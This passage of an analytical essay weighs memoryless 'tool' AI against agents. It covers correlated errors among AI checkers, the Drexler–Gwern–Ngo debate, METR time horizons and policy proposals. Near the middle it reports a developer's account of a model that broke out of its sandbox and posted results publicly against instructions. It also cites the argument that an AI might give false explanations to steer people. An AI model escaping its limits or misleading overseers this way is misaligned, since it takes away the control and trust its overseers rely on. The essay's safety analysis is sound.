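The three leading models in the third row were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Using models from different developers did not consistently reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. Adding weaker models helped more because their errors had little in common with those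 of the leading models, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

The problem looks even worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

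To estimate how often a fault would get past every checker, the operator needs to know how often all the models are wrong at once. The effective number of judges doesn't measure this. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human panels were about twice as independent, but the comparison may favour them because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

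The voting rule also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models gave, while a rule that lets any checker reject a design can use them. That rule also causes more false alarms. If each of five independent checkers wrongly rejects 5% of good designs, together they reject about 23%. A bracket service can tolerate this because it can produce another design.

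Different models are still less likely to fail together than copies of one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions to which one model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that a second model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

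All of these figures measure unintentional mistakes by models doing the same job. Drexler's condition includes different knowledge, different roles and opposed aims, not just a different brand of model. None of these studies tested all of those differences together.

### Checks of a different kind

Some shared errors come from the problem rather than the models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages. In a million tests, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of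 three.

The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous even though a small one would cover them. Drawing the points on paper would have revealed the mistake, but it appeared in versions from different developers and in different languages.

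A checker that uses a different method may therefore be more useful than another model using the same one. Jin and colleagues got better results from a single model by changing the question. In their method, the model compares the proposed answer with a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish them. A fresh instance that has seen neither answer then reports that detail. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer. For a bracket, the equivalent would be to ask how thick the metal is beside the upper left bolt instead of whether the design is sound.

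Operators can also give AI systems jobs in which neither mistakes nor collusion can make the result wrong. The commenter who was wary of AI debates favoured search programs of this kind. An AI suggests which group of bracket shapes to examine next, and ordinary software discards a group only after proving that nothing in it can meet the specification. Bad suggestions slow the search, but they can't make the software accept a bracket that fails the specification. The software would still miss a fault that the specification doesn't mention, such as slow cracking, so somebody has to bolt a few finished brackets to a test rig and shake them.

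## Can memoryless tools do the work people want from AI?

A test rig can show that a bracket is sound, but a plant manager wants something that keeps all the plant's fittings in good order, year after year, at the lowest cost. No single run of the part service can do that, though a program that strings many runs together might.

### Putting the parts together

Suppose the plant's software staff write such a program. Each night it does the following:

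1. It opens a file that holds the goal, a list of the plant's fittings and notes on what has happened so far.
2. It sends the file to a stateless planning model and asks for the next step.
3. If the next step is a new bracket, it sends a specification to the part service.
4. It forwards the finished design to a machine shop and pays for the part.
5. It adds the result to the file and stops until the following night.

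The staff have built an agent, even though every restriction on the two models is still in place. Neither model retains anything between runs or can reach past its assigned input and output, but the program around them has a goal that lasts for years, a file that records its progress, and a bank account. The file lets the system keep track of its situation and build up a plan over time, and the payment software lets it act.

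This danger led Drexler to concede in 2015 that his measures were not enough. A narrow specialist solves only part of a problem, so he expected people to combine several. He listed brains, engineering teams, market economies and large software systems as precedents for building broad abilities from narrow parts. He concluded that once researchers had made the components safe, they would have to study the architectures that join them.

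Within weeks of programmers getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, an undated online guide, cites the later examples of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which added lasting goals to existing models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rates the agency of a coding assistant that completes the current line at about 0.25, and that of a coding agent that writes, tests and corrects a whole program at about 0.6. The numbers are guesses, but the comparison is fair because the same kind of model can power both.

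People can also create a memory file by accident. In early 2023, Bing's chatbot kept nothing between conversations, but it could search the web, where people had posted its earlier conversations. It could find posts showing who had revealed its internal code name, "Sydney", and use that information when responding to that person.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool's own answer could lead people to run it as an agent. If someone asks for the best plan that the available energy, money and influence allow, that plan may be to run the AI as an agent, because the AI is itself an unusually effective resource. The tool could recommend this without any hidden aim, and a human consultant might well give the same advice. The risk applies to a tool that advises on strategy, not to one that only returns fifty dimensions.

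### The case that agents win

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps was an unrepresentative example because most software doesn't make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them, but those are the exceptions, because getting human advice is usually more trouble than it is worth.

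He also doubted that sending a plan through a person adds much safety when the person can't judge it. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading it that the protein will fold as promised. The designers could require understandable plans, but they would need a formal measure of understanding. If they scored the tool only on outcomes, it might do best by giving a false explanation that led the person to take the action it predicted would work best.

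Gwern, an independent researcher who writes under that name, argues that tools lose on both cost and intelligence. The argument about cost, set out by Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

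1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose the part service takes one minute to design a bracket and an engineer takes nine minutes to approve it. A model a hundred times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 9.01. Removing the engineer cuts it to one minute, even with the old model. The better the tool gets, the more of the remaining delay is due to the person.

In computer-assisted chess competitions, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. But chess has a clear winner. A person in the loop does more than slow the process down when people disagree about what counts as a good result, or when the law holds somebody responsible for it.

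Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. The agent does better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough experience to learn when not to act. For example, a system that chooses its own data can learn from fewer examples, and a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan.

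This half of the case is a weaker objection to the tool proposal, because many of the choices Gwern describes take place inside the computation, such as which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to think and which calculation to try next. A sealed part service can make all of these choices. For instance, it can pick the next shape to simulate based on the last result. But it can't run an experiment in the outside world. It can only recommend one, as Karnofsky suggested, and wait for somebody to carry it out. That brings back the delay, so the argument about cost is the one that defenders of tools have to answer.

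In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. Drexler's proposal requires each service to have a known task, so people have to understand how the work is divided. Ngo expected systems that learned to divide the work internally to do better, because people aren't clever enough to design the best divisions. He also noted that people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so it may be wasteful to build those abilities separately into each service.

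Something also has to decide which services to use. In the plant's program, the planning model does this. Ngo thought such an overseer would be the hardest part to keep bounded. It needs broad knowledge and long runs to follow a plan through. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and that their real disagreement was about whether such a system could compete.

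### What a single agent adds

Drexler argued in 2019 that a general agent offers no compelling value. A collection of services could do everything the agent could, just as well, and would give people more places to inspect and intervene. Putting everything inside one agent hides the complexity without removing it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates the idea with physical machines. The human body has to run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and each outperforms the body at its own job.

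Alexander found most of this convincing but had doubts about the economics. If a service that advises people is less effective than an agent that acts, he expected pressure to build the agent eventually, and he couldn't see why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered about problems with few past examples, such as defence against a nuclear attack, which seem to call for general common sense. Drexler thinks a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly can still provide a service.

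Language models supported part of Drexler's case and weakened another. A single model can translate, write code and summarise a contract, so general ability can fit into bounded roles. But in his 2019 report, Drexler had expected many specialised systems, and he argued against a single agent partly because it would be very complicated to build. Reviewing the report in 2023, he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut that argument. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably develop them, though he still saw little value in them. He called it "far from reassuring" that a language model can play a dangerous agent if prompted to.

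### How the forecasts turned out

In April 2023, forum users discussed who had been right in a thread titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One respondent thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than the supporters of tools had expected but hardly agents at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that development was plainly heading towards agents and that people would have to coordinate to prevent it. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without human involvement or to keep learning while in use, and nobody had coordinated to slow things down.

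| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012: the tool is the natural default for advanced AI | Chat assistants began close to this, but their developers now sell agents as well |
| Gwern: users and markets will prefer agents | Largely borne out, although many uses remain plain question and answer |
| Drexler, 2019: many specialised services, with little demand for a general agent | Services arrived, but mostly from a few general models, and demand for agents is strong |
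| Kokotajlo, 2023: long unsupervised series of actions and learning in use by 2028 | Long series of actions have arrived, while the weights of the main models still stay fixed in use |

During 2025, as the agents arrived, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also gave their main assistants ways to draw on a user's earlier conversations. This is persistent memory, but not learning in Kokotajlo's sense.

Gwern counts long-term memory among the resources an agent can learn to use, and memory saves people from explaining themselves again. Companies' adoption of memory shows that they expect customers to want it, but this is weaker evidence that memory improves the work than a comparison of finished work with and without it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran the same model with and without memory, but they counted privacy and safety violations rather than useful results. An operator could test the effect on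 the work by giving both versions the same month of orders and comparing the finished parts and the time customers spent on them.

Stateless tools are still normal when each request contains everything the tool needs. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* lists search engines, compilers and translation systems as powerful products that people use one request at a time. In the 2023 exchange about stateless systems, the defender added self-driving cars. Their makers trained the software beforehand and did not let it learn on the road, because any change made there would have invalidated the testing. Memory is most useful when a task depends on what was learned in earlier ones, as in a long project or a personal assistant's work. A company could therefore keep large parts of its business stateless, but probably not the parts where customers most want an agent.

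### Long runs are not long memories

A system can do a great deal of work without memory if a single run lasts long enough. METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced a measure of this called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

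*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *H* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *H* the chance is one half. If *k* were 1, the model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long.

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most the current tasks can measure reliably.

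These figures come mostly from software tasks. METR (2026) warns that the error has typically been a factor of about two in either direction, and that horizons for work that depends on looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

A horizon of sixteen hours refers to how long the work would take a person, and the model may finish it much faster. Each attempt is separate and needs no memory of earlier ones, so an operator could reset the model after every task in METR's set without lowering its score. Tools that are reset this way can still be useful, because a single run leaves room for a day's worth of skilled work. The same run also leaves room for a fairly elaborate plan, which is a safety concern.

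OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its staff's use of a model built for very long runs. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back. In one test it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its results on a public site, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model.

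Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. These findings are a developer's report on its own product, and by July the restored access had lasted only several weeks.

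A reset between tasks would not have prevented any of this, since the trouble happened within a run. Forgetting was part of the problem. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and that training the model to remember them improved its behavior. An operator therefore wants a tool that remembers everything, especially its restrictions, until the task ends and then forgets it all.

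The geometry result also suggests where sealed tools could be most useful. A mathematical proof takes hours of thought but requires no outside access, such as a bank account, and other people can check it afterwards. A model could work on such a problem in isolation for as long as the operator allows and still count as a tool. Keeping the plant's fittings in order is different because it consists largely of dealing with the outside world.

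### Strong enough to protect anyone?

A useful tool may not help much if somebody else builds a dangerous agent. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Drexler in their forum exchange. He could accept that people might control some fairly weak systems, but he asked how they would use those systems to stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later. On this view, the restrictions that make a system trustworthy also leave it too weak to stop a dangerous agent.

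Drexler replied that people should use limited systems to build defences before dangerous agents appear. The defenders move first, can commit far more physical resources than a newcomer has, and can restrict what a future adversary could obtain. Yudkowsky had asked how weak systems could "flip the tables", and Drexler described his plan as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Alexander's review gives examples of the services involved, such as programs that detect a rogue agent's activity and others that plan a response.

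Whether this works depends more on how quickly people act on the tools' advice than on how intelligent the tools are. Suppose a tool finds a flaw in a company's software and writes a correction in a minute, but the company takes three days to test and install it. An attacking agent that finds the same flaw on the first morning has most of those three days to use it. The delay doesn't matter if the company runs the tool a year before any such agent exists. Drexler's reply is therefore strong for defences that people can finish in advance, but weak for those that have to respond during an attack, when the pressure to hand decisions to an agent would be greatest.

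The plan also needs political authority, because a design tool cannot restrict what other people are allowed to own. A country that tries to build overwhelming defences may alarm its neighbours. Ngo doubted that the advantage would last, because he expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services by having a more efficient internal structure and working harder to improve themselves.

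### Rules that favour tools

If the market prefers agents, people who want tools may have to change the law. LessWrong's page on tool AI lists a 2023 post in which Yoshua Bengio argues for tool AI and for a ban on what he calls "executive AI". It also lists *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay in which the physicist Max Tegmark argues that countries should develop controllable tools under binding safety standards instead of racing to build general AI. *Keep the Future Human*, published in 2025, makes a more detailed proposal. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. He would have governments prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, partly through limits on computing power and stricter legal liability, but allow systems that lack at least one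 of the three. His proposal is looser than Drexler's design because it could allow a tool with permanent memory.

The usual objection is that people will build agents anyway. *LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes from this that if societies hold back agents and promote tools, the tools will get very good at planning, and whoever eventually builds an agent will be able to use that ability immediately. The post therefore considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive while there is less planning ability for them to use. That would make sense only if restrictions on agents were nearly certain to fail, because if they had a fair chance of working, speeding up agents would bring about the danger the policy was meant to reduce.

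Ngo objected that nobody should rely on global coordination to prevent dangerous agents, because people are generally bad at it. Kokotajlo took the same trend as a reason to coordinate. I think Gwern's economic argument also supports a common rule. A company that sticks to tools while its rivals sell agents will lose customers, and a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage.

Enforcement is harder than either side suggests. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which a government can find. But the plant manager's nightly program, which turns two permitted tools into an agent, could fit on a page, and a rule about models alone would miss it. A rule about finished products could be based on whether the product acts without a person's approval and what information it keeps between runs, both of which an inspector could check. That would cover companies with something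 to lose, but not somebody who writes a similar program at home.

### Harm that a person asks for

None of the restrictions prevent a person from using a tool to do harm. Gwern makes this point even about a successfully boxed oracle. According to Alexander's review, Drexler worried more about human misuse than about rogue services. His examples ranged from criminals and hostile armies to companies that might build an endlessly addictive social network. Alexander connects this with Paul Christiano's concern that AI services may do most for people whose aims are easy to measure, such as increasing clicks or profits, because it is hard to measure whether a service improves anyone's life.

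Two of the restrictions can make misuse harder to catch. The part service isn't told what a bracket is for, which protects the customer's privacy and keeps the model from taking the people involved into account when it plans. But this also leaves the model with no basis for refusing to design a weapon part that looks like any other bracket. And because every order goes to a fresh copy of the model, a customer can divide a dangerous device into forty harmless-looking parts, and no copy will receive more than one.

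The operator can make up for some of this outside the model. A separate program, or a person, can keep the orders, link those from the same customer and look for parts that fit together. The company would then hold the kind of accumulated record that the reset keeps from the model, and would have to protect it from the model, thieves and its own staff.
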